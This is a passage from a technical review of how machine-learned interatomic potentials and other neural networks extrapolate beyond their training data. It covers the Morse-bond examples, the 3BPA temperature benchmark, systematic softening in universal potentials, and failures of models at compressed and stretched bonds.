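For the Morse bond, suppose that the model continues with the slope it had at the edge of its data. (The theorem counts distance from the origin of the input. Developers usually shift inputs so that their mean is zero, which here puts the origin at about 1.05 Å, inside the training range.) The slope at 0.9 Å is −4.9 eV/Å, so the prediction at 0.5 Å is

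0.22 + 4.9 × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 eV

instead of 13.3. At 1.2 Å the slope is 4.0 eV/Å, and the prediction at 3.0 Å is

0.49 + 4.0 × 1.8 ≈ 7.6 eV

instead of 4.3. The repulsive wall becomes a gentle ramp. In the other direction the bond never breaks, because the model pulls the atoms together with the same 4 eV/Å at any distance.

### When a straight line is the right answer

This tendency is an advantage if the target function is itself linear and the training data cover enough directions. Xu and colleagues proved that the same kind of two-layer network converges to the correct linear function, with increasing data, if the region that the data come from contains a connected set that meets every direction from the origin. A cube or a sphere around the origin meets this condition. In the ideal case, with d input variables, 2d examples determine the function exactly if they are d mutually perpendicular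 vectors and their negatives.

When Xu and colleagues broke this condition by holding one input constant during training, or by allowing some inputs to take only positive values, errors outside the data became much larger, even though the target was still linear. Because the network is more flexible than an ordinary linear regression, it needs more evidence. The regression can identify a linear function from any d independent examples. A set of molecules in which one bond angle never changes also lacks directions, as does a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts. Xu and colleagues use the camel example to connect their theorem to spurious correlations.

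### Other activation functions

The straight line comes from the ReLU, and a different activation function gives a different continuation. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) gives an example from another field, the slow settling of soil under a load. Three networks were trained on the first two years of settlement and used to predict it up to ten years. All three fitted the training data to within 2 to 3 mm. The ReLU network then predicted that the soil would keep sinking at a steady rate. The networks with tanh and sigmoid activations, S-shaped functions that level off on both sides, predicted that the sinking would stop too early. None of the three reproduced the real curve, which flattens gradually.

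Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate well when the activation resembles the target function. A tanh network extrapolated a tanh function, as long as the training range included the flat parts. A two-layer network with the activation x² extrapolated quadratic functions, but a four-layer one did not, because stacking squares produces higher powers. Choosing the activation can therefore build knowledge of the target into the network, and *Robust extrapolation using physics-related activation functions in neural networks for nuclear masses* (2025) reports much better extrapolation with activations chosen from physics.

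### Return to the mean

Kernel methods with a local kernel behave differently. A Gaussian process, the probabilistic version of kernel regression, adds a constant m to the usual weighted sum over the training examples:

f(x) = m + α₁K(x, x₁) + … + α_M K(x, x_M)

The constant is the prior mean, the value that the developer assumes before seeing any data. With a Gaussian kernel, every term in the sum tends to zero as x moves away from all the training points, and therefore

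f(x) → m.

The slope also tends to zero, so the predicted force vanishes. The kernel's width determines how quickly this happens. For the kernel exp(−50|x − x′|²), which has a width of 0.1 Å, the value at x = 0.5 Å with the nearest training point at x′ = 0.9 Å is exp(−8), or about 0.0003. The weights can be large and have opposite signs, so the prediction may still swing up and down before it settles.

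The result depends on m. If the developer of a model for the Morse bond sets m to the average training energy, which is 0.14 eV for evenly spaced distances, the model predicts that a broken bond is almost as stable as an intact one. If m is instead the energy of two separate atoms, 4.5 eV, the prediction at 3.0 Å is only 0.2 eV too high, and the predicted force of zero is almost correct. This model extrapolates well to long distances because its developer supplied the right energy for them, but its prediction at 0.5 Å is 8.8 eV too low.

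The formula for f(x) also covers the result of Xu and colleagues if m = 0 and K is the neural tangent kernel. Unlike a local kernel, this one grows roughly in proportion to the size of x, so the weighted sum grows linearly instead of shrinking to zero.

### Drift towards a constant

Deep networks with many inputs often approach a constant too, although nobody has given them a prior mean. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, observed that predictions become more alike as inputs become less like the training data. The value they approach is often close to the optimal constant solution, the best prediction that a model could make without looking at the input:

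f* = the value of f that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

where L is the loss and the yᵢ are the training labels. For squared error, setting the derivative of Σ(f − yᵢ)² to zero shows that f* is the average label. For a classifier it is the share of each class in the training data.

The evidence comes from eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews. The test sets included blurred and noisy pictures, sketches in place of photographs, and skin images from other countries. Kang and colleagues measured how unusual each test set was by training a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. A score of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell the two apart, and a score of 1 means it always can. The higher the score, the closer the predictions came to f*. The pattern held for three loss functions. One of them makes the network predict a standard deviation along with a mean,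 and that standard deviation increased on unusual inputs, which rules out the simple explanation that all outputs shrink towards zero.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the inner layers. Each layer multiplies its features φ by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b. Trained weight matrices respond strongly to only a few directions, and the features of training inputs lie mostly along those directions. The features of an unusual input lie partly outside them, so the product Wφ is smaller. This loss accumulates across layers until the biases dominate the output. When they set the features in a late layer to zero, the remaining layers produced an output very close to f*. They also proved parts of this mechanism for simplified ReLU networks that sort inputs into two classes.

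The pattern has exceptions. A digit classifier's predictions moved away from the constant on images deliberately altered to fool it. The same happened in a network that estimates age from faces when the images contained impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over an image. The network's age estimates rose with the noise, and Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles. In the product reviews, they kept only the test examples that the model had misclassified. Models are often less confident when they are wrong, so this choice may have strengthened the drift toward the constant. The researchers say they can't yet predict when the drift will occur, and they did not test molecules.

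*Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that unlimited linear growth and drift to a constant, which seem incompatible, are each correct under their own conditions. A classifier's outputs are probabilities and cannot diverge, many networks contain normalisation layers that keep the features bounded, and in high dimensions the output for a distant input may be little more than the bias. These reasons explain only part of the drift, because Kang and colleagues saw the same loss of signal in networks without normalisation, and the drift also occurred with squared error, where nothing limits the output. The type of shift probably matters as well. Xu and colleagues moved outward along a ray, which makes the input larger, and a ReLU network without biases doubles its output when its input doubles. Rotating or blurring a picture changes the pattern of pixels much more than the overall magnitude of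 their values, so the features can lose their alignment with the weights without growing.

The table compares the continuations of the Morse bond. The constant is the average training energy, 0.14 eV.

| | True value | Straight line | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy at 0.5 Å (eV) | 13.3 | 2.2 | 0.14 |
| Slope at 0.5 Å (eV/Å) | −84 | −4.9 | 0 |
| Energy at 3.0 Å (eV) | 4.3 | 7.6 | 0.14 |
| Slope at 3.0 Å (eV/Å) | 0.3 | 4.0 | 0 |

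In a simulation, two atoms that collide with an energy of 3 eV should turn back at 0.70 Å. On the straight line they get as close as 0.33 Å, and on the constant nothing stops them. At 3.0 Å the constant has nearly the right force, but its energy is 4.2 eV too low. *Exactness at Inference* considers convergence to a constant the more dangerous error in some respects, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than an extreme one. This seems right for energies. A prediction of 0.14 eV is typical of the training data, so a user who saw only that number would have no reason to question it.

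### From one bond to a real learned potential

Real learned potentials differ from this example, so it shows the mechanism but not their exact errors. A pure ReLU network would be a poor choice for energies, because its forces are constant on each straight piece and jump at the hinges. Käser and colleagues note that activation functions must be differentiable for a model to supply forces and vibrational frequencies. Many learned potentials use smooth functions such as the SiLU, x/(1 + exp(−x)), which resembles a ReLU with a rounded corner. The SiLU is almost equal to x for large positive x and almost zero for large negative x, so it behaves much like a ReLU far from the data.

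The input representation matters at least as much. With a cutoff of 5 Å, a strictly local model predicts zero force between two atoms 6 Å apart, regardless of its training data at 1.2 Å. The steady pull in the example must therefore fade out before the cutoff, though not necessarily at the right distance or to the right energy. The representation can also fail at short distances. Suppose a descriptor consists of narrow Gaussian functions of distance, all centred between 0.9 and 1.2 Å. At 0.5 Å all its entries are close to zero, just as for an atom with no neighbours, so the network gives nearly the same output for a violent collision as for an isolated atom.

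*Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) describes networks with tanh activations whose predictions for a material became more alike under extreme compression, when one would expect them to diverge. The researchers examined the outputs of the last activation for graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, and found that the obvious explanation, saturation, did not fully account for the effect alone. Saturation occurs when every tanh unit reaches its flat part and the output stops changing. SchNet, a graph network, showed a similar effect. The straight line's tendency to make the repulsive wall too shallow also has a counterpart in real models, known as softening.

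### Structure that supplies the nonlinearity

If networks extrapolate linear functions well and most others badly, a developer can try to build the non-linear steps of a calculation into the architecture or the input features, so that the network only has to learn the linear steps. Xu and colleagues call this linear algorithmic alignment.

Their first illustration is the shortest route through a network of roads. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds it by repeating the update

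d(u) = the minimum over neighbours v of [d(v) + w(v, u)]

where d(v) is the shortest known distance to v and w(v, u) is the length of the road from v to u. A standard message-passing network adds up the messages from a node's neighbours, so its learned parts would have to imitate the minimum, which is not linear. If the architecture takes the minimum instead, the learned part only has to add two numbers. Both versions can fit the training range, but the difference shows outside it. Xu and colleagues trained on graphs of 20 to 40 nodes with road lengths from 1 to 5, and tested on graphs of 50 to 70 nodes with lengths up to 10. Networks with the built-in minimum extrapolated well, and those that summed messages did not.

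Varied training data are still necessary. For the related task of finding the largest number of neighbours any node has, the researchers proved that a simple network with a built-in maximum learns the correct function if the training graphs are diverse enough. Rings don't meet this condition because every node has two neighbours, and in experiments the networks trained on them had higher errors.

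Their physical experiment is closer to atoms. A graph network had to predict the velocities of three stars, one of them heavy and at the centre, a moment later. Gravity changes the velocity of star u by an amount proportional to

Σ_v m_v (x_v − x_u) / |x_v − x_u|³

where m_v and x_v are the mass and position of each other star. The training set had 10,000 examples in which all stars were at least 30 metres apart. One test set had distances of 1 to 20 metres, and at 1 metre gravity is 900 times as strong as at 30. Another test set doubled the range of masses. Xu and colleagues trained one version on masses, positions and velocities alone. The other version also received, for each pair of stars, the corresponding term of the sum above. That term adds no information, because it follows from the masses and positions, but it turns the remaining task into addition and multiplication by a constant.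 The version with the extra feature extrapolated much better to unseen masses and distances, while the feature made less difference within the training range.

The new inputs were still far outside the training data. At 1 metre, the extra feature was hundreds of times larger than any value used in training. The network still worked there because it extrapolates in a straight line, which was now the correct continuation.

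The same approach works for the Morse bond. Define s = exp(−2(r − 1)). The energy becomes

V = 4.5 (1 − s)² = 4.5 − 9s + 4.5s²

which is linear in the two features s and s². Three exact training points determine the three coefficients, and the fit is then correct at every distance. This is cheating, of course, because the feature already contains the right exponent. With a slightly wrong one, s = exp(−1.5(r − 1)), a fit through the energies at 0.9, 1.05 and 1.2 Å gives 9.5 eV at 0.5 Å, which is much closer to 13.3 than the straight line's 2.2. At 3.0 Å it gives 6.7 eV, still far above 4.3, and the energy needed to break the bond comes out as 7.4 eV instead of 4.5. The curve has a steep wall and levels off at long range, as it should, but its height is wrong. An approximate feature can correct the shape of an extrapolation without making it accurate.

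The exact law of gravity was known in the star experiment, but no comparably simple formula gives the energy of many interacting electrons, so developers of learned potentials can build in only part of the answer. Käser and colleagues attribute the poor extrapolation of neural-network potentials to a functional form without a physical basis. They note that kernels, by contrast, can be chosen to decay as the true long-range interaction does, and that polynomials in exp(−r/λ), where λ is a fixed length, give a qualitatively correct limit at large distances. Kohata (2026), in *Generalizing Abell–Tersoff bond-order potential*, goes further by starting from an established formula for the strength of chemical bonds. Xu and colleagues proved their hypothesis only for a simplified case, and they acknowledge that finding the right non-linear step usually takes expert knowledge or an extensive search.

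## What happens when the temperature rises?

A molecule moves away from its training data gradually as it gets hotter. An experimenter can therefore use temperature to increase the degree of extrapolation in steps. In a simulation at a constant temperature T, a structure with energy E occurs with a probability proportional to its Boltzmann weight,

exp(−E/kT)

where k is Boltzmann's constant. The product kT is 0.026 eV at 300 K and 0.103 eV at 1200 K. Structures high on the energy surface are rare at both temperatures, but much less so at the higher one. Compared with a structure at the bottom of a valley, one at the top of a 0.3 eV barrier has a weight of about 0.00001 at 300 K and 0.055 at 1200 K. A hot simulation therefore often crosses passes that a cold one almost never reaches.

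### How far heating moves a molecule

A rough calculation shows the size of the shift for a molecule with 27 atoms, which has 3 × 27 − 6 = 75 vibrations. Suppose that each vibration behaves like a spring (the harmonic approximation) and that the nuclei follow classical mechanics, as they do in most simulations. Each vibration then has an average potential energy of kT/2, and the molecule has

75 × kT/2 = 0.97 eV at 300 K, 1.9 eV at 600 K and 3.9 eV at 1200 K

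above its minimum. The energy fluctuates around this average with a standard deviation of √(75/2) × kT, or 0.16 eV at 300 K and 0.63 eV at 1200 K. At 300 K, the chance of finding the molecule with 3.9 eV or more is about 10⁻²⁸. No simulation at room temperature will ever produce a typical 1200 K structure.

The individual vibrations change far less. A spring's displacement follows a bell curve whose width grows as √T, so the width only doubles between 300 and 1200 K. Even at 1200 K, a given vibration stays within three of its 300 K standard deviations 87% of the time. But all 75 vibrations are within that range at once in 82% of structures at 300 K, 7.5% at 600 K and only 0.002% at 1200 K. A hot structure therefore almost always has at least one vibration outside the range, although most of its vibrations are within it.

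Real molecules also have bonds that rotate freely, which don't behave like springs, so these figures are only estimates.

### The 3BPA benchmark

The most widely used temperature test comes from Kovács, van der Oord and colleagues (2021), in *Linear Atomic Cluster Expansion Force Fields for Organic Molecules*. They considered the molecules in the usual benchmarks too rigid, so they chose 3-(benzyloxy)pyridin-2-amine (3BPA), a drug-like molecule with 27 atoms. Three consecutive bonds in it can rotate, and the energy as a function of the three dihedral angles, which describe the twists around these bonds, has many local minima.

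Kovács and colleagues ran a short simulation from each point on a grid of the three angles, using an existing learned potential called ANI-1x. The resulting 7,000 structures clustered in five pockets. They then ran 25-picosecond simulations at 300, 600 and 1200 K from one structure in each pocket, took 460 snapshots from each trajectory and recomputed the energies and forces with DFT. The standard training set contains 500 random snapshots from 300 K. The other snapshots form three test sets, one for each temperature. The trajectories mostly stayed in separate pockets at 300 K but easily crossed the barriers between them at 1200 K.

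If the snapshots are evenly spaced, they are only about 50 femtoseconds apart, so many 300 K test structures come just before or after a training structure. This may make the 300 K errors smaller than they would be on an independent simulation. The 1200 K set is more a stress test than a realistic condition, because most organic molecules decompose above about 1000 K, as the same researchers note.

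### Errors at three temperatures

The table gives the force RMSE in meV/Å. The MACE results come from Batatia and colleagues, and those for BOTNet, a related message-passing network, come from *The Design Space of E(3)-Equivariant Atom-Centered Interatomic Potentials* (Batatia, Batzner and colleagues, 2022). The rest come from Kovács and colleagues. Linear ACE is a linear fit to polynomial descriptors that involve up to four atoms at a time. sGDML is a kernel method that compares whole molecules. ANI-2x is a general-purpose neural network for organic molecules, and the classical force field is a conventional formula that treats bonds and angles as springs.

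| Model | Training structures | 300 K | 600 K | 1200 K | Growth from 300 to 1200 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE (2022) | 500 | 8.8 | 21.8 | 62.0 | 7.0 times |
| BOTNet (2022) | 500 | 11.0 | 26.7 | 81.1 | 7.4 times |
| Linear ACE (2021) | 500 | 27.1 | 64.3 | 187.0 | 6.9 times |
| Fine-tuned ANI (2021) | 8.9 million, then 500 | 42.8 | 71.7 | 129.6 | 3.0 times |
| sGDML (2021) | 500 | 46.2 | 439.2 | 711.1 | 15.4 times |
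| ANI-2x (2021) | 8.9 million | 84.4 | 102.8 | 139.6 | 1.7 times |
| GAP (2021) | 500 | 87.3 | 151.9 | 305.5 | 3.5 times |
| Classical force field (2021) | 500 | 302.8 | 407.9 | 670.9 | 2.2 times |

Every model becomes less accurate as the temperature rises, but their ranking also changes. sGDML is nearly twice as accurate as GAP at 300 K, the training temperature, but its error is more than twice GAP's at 1200 K. Linear ACE is likewise more accurate than the fine-tuned ANI at 300 K and less accurate than it at 1200 K. Someone who tested only at the training temperature would therefore choose the worse model of each pair for use at 1200 K.

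ANI-2x has the second-largest error of the learned potentials at 300 K, but its error grows least as the temperature rises. It was trained on 8.9 million structures, according to Kohata. These are not snapshots of 3BPA at 300 K, so raising the test temperature does not move the test set away from its training data as it does for the other models. Fine-tuning ANI-2x on the 500 cold structures halved its error at 300 K but reduced it by only 7% at 1200 K.

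However, a model with a small growth factor can still be inaccurate. If its errors were equally large at every temperature, its factor would be 1. MACE, trained on only 500 structures, has one of the larger factors, yet its error at 1200 K is less than half that of ANI-2x.

The collapse of sGDML between 300 and 600 K probably has to do with how it compares whole molecules. The other learned potentials in the table add up contributions from local environments, and most of these still resemble the training data in a hot molecule. sGDML can't take advantage of this local similarity because it compares the complete structure with each training structure. At 600 K, by the estimate above, more than 90% of structures have at least one vibration outside its usual range.

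### How much of the growth is extrapolation?

Hot molecules also have larger forces. A spring's force is proportional to its displacement, and typical displacements double between 300 and 1200 K, so typical forces double too. The error of a model with a constant percentage error would therefore also double. The classical force field comes close to this. The error of ANI-2x grows by less, so relative to the forces it is slightly more accurate on the hot structures. The error of MACE grows by a factor of 3.5 even relative to the forces.

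In a control experiment that separates the effects better, Kovács and colleagues trained the same models on a mixed set of 133 snapshots from each of the three temperatures, so 1200 K was part of the training distribution.

| Model | Error at 1200 K, trained at 300 K | Error at 1200 K, mixed training | Growth from 300 to 1200 K, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ACE | 187.0 | 118.4 | 3.9 times |
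| sGDML | 711.1 | 177.1 | 3.2 times |
| GAP | 305.5 | 217.8 | 2.5 times |
| Fine-tuned ANI | 129.6 | 131.0 | 2.3 times |
| Classical force field | 670.9 | 634.3 | 2.1 times |

The errors still grow by a factor of 2 to 4, even though the training data now include hot structures. Hot structures have larger forces and vary more, so the same amount of data covers them less densely. Adding hot training data cuts the error (from the first column to the second) by 75% for sGDML, by 37% for linear ACE and not at all for the fine-tuned ANI, whose pretraining apparently made up for the missing temperatures. The classical force field improves little because its fixed formula can't use the extra information. These percentages probably understate how much of the error comes from extrapolation, because 133 hot structures are few and a model trained on 500 would presumably do better still.

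Neither comparison shows where in the molecule the errors occur. Most atomic environments in a hot structure are still ordinary, so the factor of 7 for MACE could come from a moderate loss of accuracy everywhere or from large errors at a few stretched bonds. Sorting the errors by how densely the training data sample each atom's environment, as Zeni and colleagues did for metals, would help distinguish these cases.

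### Models that agree at 300 K and differ at 1200 K

If the training data don't fully determine the fit, models that agree on cold structures should be able to differ on hot ones. The design-space study by Batatia and colleagues contains many examples, because they changed one component of a network at a time and retrained it on the same 500 structures.

One such component is the self-connection, which carries an atom's previous features over to the next round of message passing and gives the network the atom's element again. Removing it raised the force error of NequIP, another message-passing network, from 11.6 to 15.8 meV/Å at 300 K and from 97 to 226 meV/Å at 1200 K.

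Normalisation had a similar effect. BOTNet divides the sum of the messages an atom receives by the average number of neighbours. The weights could absorb this constant, so it changes the path that training takes but not the functions the network can represent. Leaving it out raised the error by 20% at 300 K, from 11.0 to 13.2 meV/Å, and by 70% at 1200 K, from 81.5 to 138.5 meV/Å. Training found different solutions with and without the constant, and they differed mostly outside the training data.

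Retraining the full BOTNet from different random starting weights changed its 1200 K error by only about 1.5 meV/Å, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of this size. The normalisation is a clear case of inductive bias that comes from the training process alone.

### Slices through rotated structures

The benchmark has a fourth test set that involves no heating. It consists of dihedral slices, in which two of the three dihedral angles stay fixed, the third turns through a full circle, and the rest of the molecule relaxes to its lowest energy. Many of these slices include combinations of angles absent from the training set.

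Batatia and colleagues describe the slices as far from the training data, yet MACE has a force error of only 16.5 meV/Å on them, compared with 21.8 at 600 K. BOTNet and linear ACE also have lower errors on the slices (20.0 and 39.2 meV/Å) than at 600 K. This is probably because the relaxed structures have ordinary bond lengths and small forces, so only the twist is unfamiliar. At 600 K, all 75 coordinates are moderately displaced, which is harder for the models to handle.

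The slices are most useful for checking the shape of the surface. The design-space study compares three of them. Linear ACE, NequIP and BOTNet all follow the DFT curve well on the two slices that pass near some training structures. On the third, which has no training structures nearby, linear ACE still gives a smooth curve with the right shape, but it overestimates the rotation barriers by about a factor of two. NequIP and BOTNet get the barrier heights nearly right.

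Kovács and colleagues also mapped the energy as a function of two angles, in the plane with the fewest training points. The GAP map lacked or blurred some of the most basic features, and the fine-tuned ANI map had peaks that were too high and too broad. The classical force field reproduced most of the landscape and put the lowest minimum in the right place, although its force error at 300 K was seven times that of the fine-tuned ANI. Its formula contains a periodic term for each twist, so it has the right general shape where data are missing. sGDML, which did badly on the hot structures, also reproduced the landscape well, but misplaced the lowest minimum. The average error over a hot test set would not have shown that these two models got most of the landscape right.

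### Energy errors and their units

Energy errors grow faster than force errors. At the three temperatures, MACE has energy errors of 3.0, 9.7 and 29.8 meV, linear ACE has 7.1, 24.0 and 85.3 meV, and sGDML has 9.1, 485 and 775 meV. Some of this growth is again due to scale, since the spread of the energies themselves grows fourfold from 300 to 1200 K in the harmonic estimate.

These figures are for the whole molecule. The original tables give the unit only as meV, but the errors are too large to be per atom. If GAP's 22.8 meV at 300 K were per atom, its error for the molecule would be 0.62 eV. That is about four times the natural spread of the energy at this temperature, and a model that always predicted the average would do better. Other papers use energies per atom. *Field theoretic atomistics* (2025), for example, reports its 3BPA energies in meV per atom, which makes the same error look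 27 times smaller.

An energy error ε changes the Boltzmann weight of a structure by a factor of exp(ε/kT). At 1200 K, the typical error changes a weight by a factor of 1.3 for MACE, 2.3 for linear ACE and about 1,800 for sGDML. A constant error would cancel, because only energy differences matter, but an RMSE doesn't show how much of the error is constant. Kovács and colleagues stress energy accuracy because the energies determine how often each structure should appear in a simulation, even though the forces drive it.

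### Results since 2022

Researchers still use 3BPA to test new models. *Node-Equivariant Message Passing for Efficient and Accurate Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) introduced NEMP, a message-passing network that combines information per atom instead of per pair of atoms. On 3BPA, NEMP was about as accurate as MACE with one to two orders of magnitude less computation, and more accurate than the other models tested, including NequIP and linear ACE.

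The measured energies span 1.1 eV in the training set and about 4.5 eV in the high-temperature test sets. Several hundred random samples from a bell curve span about six standard deviations, so the harmonic estimate of the range is 1.0 eV at 300 K and 3.8 eV at 1200 K, close to the measured values.

Because of this gap, Zhang and Guo replaced some of the small neural networks inside NEMP with linear maps for this benchmark. They kept the neural networks for liquid water, where the test data were of the same kind as the training data. The choice fits Xu and colleagues' finding that networks extrapolate best when they have to learn only linear steps. But it depended on knowing that the model would be tested on hotter structures, and users of a learned potential often don't know that in advance.

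*Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (Willow, Park and colleagues, 2025) includes the benchmark in a study of uncertainty estimates for a network called RACE. *Field theoretic atomistics* reports higher force errors than those of established learned potentials. Kohata's August 2026 comparison lists nine models, including a new bond-order potential with an error of 118 meV/Å at 1200 K. Of these, the 2022 MACE model still has the lowest errors at every temperature. In these comparisons, the newer designs have reduced the computation needed without clearly improving extrapolation from 500 low-temperature structures.

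### Other molecules and other temperatures

The factors by which errors grew for 3BPA don't carry over to other molecules. The design-space study repeated the test with acetylacetone, a 15-atom molecule in which a hydrogen atom can jump between two oxygen atoms. The models again trained on 500 structures from 300 K, but the hot test set came from 600 K. The force error rose from 6.3 to 29.8 meV/Å for BOTNet and from 16.7 to 41.8 meV/Å for linear ACE. Batatia and colleagues found a rise from 5.1 to 22.4 meV/Å for MACE.

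Doubling the temperature multiplied the error on acetylacetone by 4.4 for MACE and 4.7 for BOTNet, compared with about 2.5 for the same doubling on 3BPA. For linear ACE, the factor was 2.5 on acetylacetone and 2.4 on 3BPA. The training data may explain part of the difference. The 3BPA set draws on five separate pockets, while the acetylacetone structures come from one long simulation in which one of the main dihedral angles stayed below 30°.

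All these tests use structures from simulations run without the tested model. Kovács and colleagues also tested models on structures from the models' own simulations. They trained the models on 1,000 structures of each of ten small molecules, sampled at 500 K. With each model, they then ran five simulations of less than a picosecond each, at several temperatures between 350 and 950 K, and recomputed the visited structures with DFT.

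The force errors rose with temperature, most slowly for linear ACE, and the model that was best near 500 K was usually also best at higher temperatures. The researchers stopped some simulations because the molecule had fallen into a hole, a region where the model predicts far too low an energy. This happened most often with GAP, and at the highest temperatures also with linear ACE and ANI. Their graphs show no points for these cases, so the error curves leave out the worst failures.

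sGDML never failed in this way and kept every molecule intact even at 950 K. The same method had the largest force error of all on 3BPA at 1200 K. Kovács and colleagues warn that such extreme stability is not necessarily realistic, since a model can also keep a molecule together by making its bonds too hard to break.

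## What happens at stretched, squeezed and other unseen geometries?

Heating displaces all the atoms in a molecule at once, but other structures differ from the training data in more specific ways. An atom at a surface lacks many of its usual neighbours, a compressed crystal has short distances everywhere, and a reacting molecule may have one bond half broken. Tests on such structures show the direction of a model's errors as well as their size.

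### Softening

Deng, Choi and colleagues tested three learned potentials for inorganic crystals, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, on six tasks in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (2024; journal version 2025). The models were trained on data from the Materials Project, a public database of DFT calculations.

One task was to predict the surface energy, the cost per unit area of cutting a crystal:

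γ = (E_slab − E_bulk) / 2A

where E_slab is the energy of a thin slab with two exposed faces of area A, and E_bulk is the energy of the same atoms inside the crystal. For 147 surfaces of 29 elements and compounds, nearly all predictions were too low. So were most predictions for about 130 point defects, such as missing or misplaced atoms, and the predicted energies of mixing calcium oxide with magnesium oxide. In a simulation with these models, surfaces and defects would form too easily.

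The models also underestimated the highest vibrational frequency, relative to DFT, in more than 90% of 229 materials. A spring's frequency grows with the square root of its stiffness, so a stiffness 14% too low makes the frequency 7% too low. The fifth task used 470 paths along which a magnesium ion can move through a crystal. The models underestimated most of the energy barriers, with mean absolute errors of 0.30 eV for MACE-MP-0, 0.39 eV for CHGNet and 0.49 eV for M3GNet. At 300 K, a barrier that is 0.30 eV too low makes the predicted jump rate about 100,000 times too high.

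For the last task, Deng and colleagues simulated 1,000 crystals at 1000 K, took ten structures from each simulation and strained some of them by 3%. For each crystal they plotted the predicted force components F̂ against the DFT values F and fitted a straight line. They call its slope the softening scale. For a line through the origin it is

s = Σ F F̂ / Σ F²

If s is 0.86, the predicted forces are typically 14% too small. For each of the three models, s was below 1 in more than 90% of the crystals.

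Deng and colleagues attribute the softening to how the training data were generated. Most of the structures come from relaxations, calculations that move the atoms downhill in energy until the forces vanish. These structures therefore lie near the bottom of a valley, where forces are small, and the fitted surface is not curved enough further up. A version of M3GNet with better-sampled training data was less soft, which supports this explanation. But a larger version of CHGNet, also trained on the Materials Project, was less soft too, so model size seems to matter as well. Google DeepMind's GNoME became less soft with 89 million training structures, but some softening remained.

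Sparse training data easily explain why the errors are large, but less easily why they have the same sign. A model could just as well make a poorly sampled slope too steep as too shallow, and some models trained on other data do make it too steep.

### Correction with a single structure

If all forces are too small by the same factor, one number can correct them. Deng and colleagues multiplied the energy predicted by CHGNet by a constant c, which also multiplies every force by c. They fitted c to a single high-energy structure of the crystal Li₂B₃PO₈ and left all other parameters unchanged. On other structures of this crystal, the slope rose from 0.859 to 0.965, and the mean absolute force error fell from 0.190 to 0.166 eV/Å.

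The improvement confirms that the softening is real. A slope below 1 would not be enough to show this, because a model that minimises squared error from incomplete information makes predictions that vary less than the labels, even on familiar data. Scaling up such a model's forces would not make it more accurate.

Deng and colleagues conclude that a considerable part of the error is systematic, and that this is why foundation models need so little data for fine-tuning. The correction removed three quarters of the error in the slope, but only 13% of the average force error. Even a perfect slope would have left an average force error of 0.162 eV/Å, and across the 1,000 crystals, correcting the slope could have reduced the error by about 15%. Most of the force error therefore varies from atom to atom and structure to structure. The systematic part can still do more harm than its size suggests,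 because it doesn't cancel along a path as random errors partly do.

Retraining all of CHGNet's parameters on ten structures lowered the error further, to 0.125 eV/Å. In both cases the training and test structures came from one simulation of one crystal. The slope varies between crystals, so a constant fitted to one may not suit another.

### Atoms pushed together

At short distances, two bare protons repel each other with an energy of 14.4/r eV, with r in ångströms. In heavier atoms, the inner electrons screen part of the repulsion. Ordinary simulations almost never reach such distances, so a training set may contain no examples of them. *PET-MAD, a lightweight universal interatomic potential for advanced materials modeling* (2025) describes the result as artificial dimers, pairs of atoms that essentially merge into a single point because nothing in the model keeps them apart. PET-MAD's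 developers avoided this by including many short distances in the training data.

Others add a fixed formula for the repulsion. *AceFF* (2026) compares several current models on ethane, with the carbon–carbon bond at lengths from unphysically short to broken. OrbMol and AceFF-2-OMol, which contain an explicit repulsion formula called ZBL, reproduced the steep wall in the DFT curve. UMA-s-1.2, a small version of the Universal Model for Atoms, reproduced it without such a formula, so a model can also learn the wall from its training data.

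### Bonds pulled apart

The energy of a stretched bond should level off, as in the Morse curve. In the ethane test, ANI-2x greatly overestimated the bond's strength, while UMA-s-1.2 and AceFF-2-OMol underestimated it. OrbMol's energy jumped between 5 and 6 Å, possibly because of its cutoff. AIMNet2 and AceFF-2 came close to the DFT curve. Both include an electrostatic term that acts beyond the cutoff.

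In *Are Neural Scaling Laws Leading Quantum Chemistry Astray?*, Lee and Dieng (2025) trained SchNet networks of several sizes on up to 100,000 stable organic molecules, then tested them on H₂ to see whether more data of the same kind would help. The error on ordinary molecules fell steadily as the data and the networks grew, but the predicted curve of energy against bond length for H₂ did not improve. It was almost flat, with a slight maximum near 0.77 Å, where the minimum should be. No two atoms in the training data were closer than 0.96 Å, and the smallest training molecules had three atoms.

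A second dataset contained 15 kinds of two-atom molecule, but not H₂. It also contained about 51,000 structures at saddle points, where bonds are partly broken. Networks trained on it produced a recognisable energy well, but with kinks and the wrong behaviour at short distances.

Lee and Dieng also tested five foundation models, four of them trained on OMol25, a set of more than 100 million DFT calculations. The models did well on H₂, but their curves for molecules such as Li₂, N₂ and F₂ had kinks or diverged, even though OMol25 contains 61,498 two-atom systems. All five also predicted that two bare protons attract each other, with a binding energy of about 22 eV even at long distances. A system without electrons is far from ordinary chemistry, so the proton result matters less in practice than the kinks.

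Part of the disagreement on stretched bonds may come from the reference calculation. Lee and Dieng used spin-restricted DFT, which forces the electrons to stay in pairs even when the atoms are far apart. For H₂ this gives a dissociation energy of 9.0 eV, compared with 4.7 eV from the more accurate CCSD(T). A model trained on labels that treat spin differently should not match the spin-restricted curve.

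Lee and Dieng conclude that scaling alone is not enough. Later work on UMA, one of the models they tested, shows that some of its failures were avoidable. *Cross Learning between Electronic Structure Theories* (2025) found many spurious minima and sign changes of the force in the two-atom curves of UMA 1.1, but few in those of two recent MACE models. UMA's developers then revised the training procedure and the proportions of the training data for version 1.2. According to *UMA* (2025), the new curves were smooth even without two-atom systems in the training data, but they were inaccurate, with a mean absolute error of 2.4 eV in the molecular version of the model. Adding two-atom data reduced the error to 0.06 eV.

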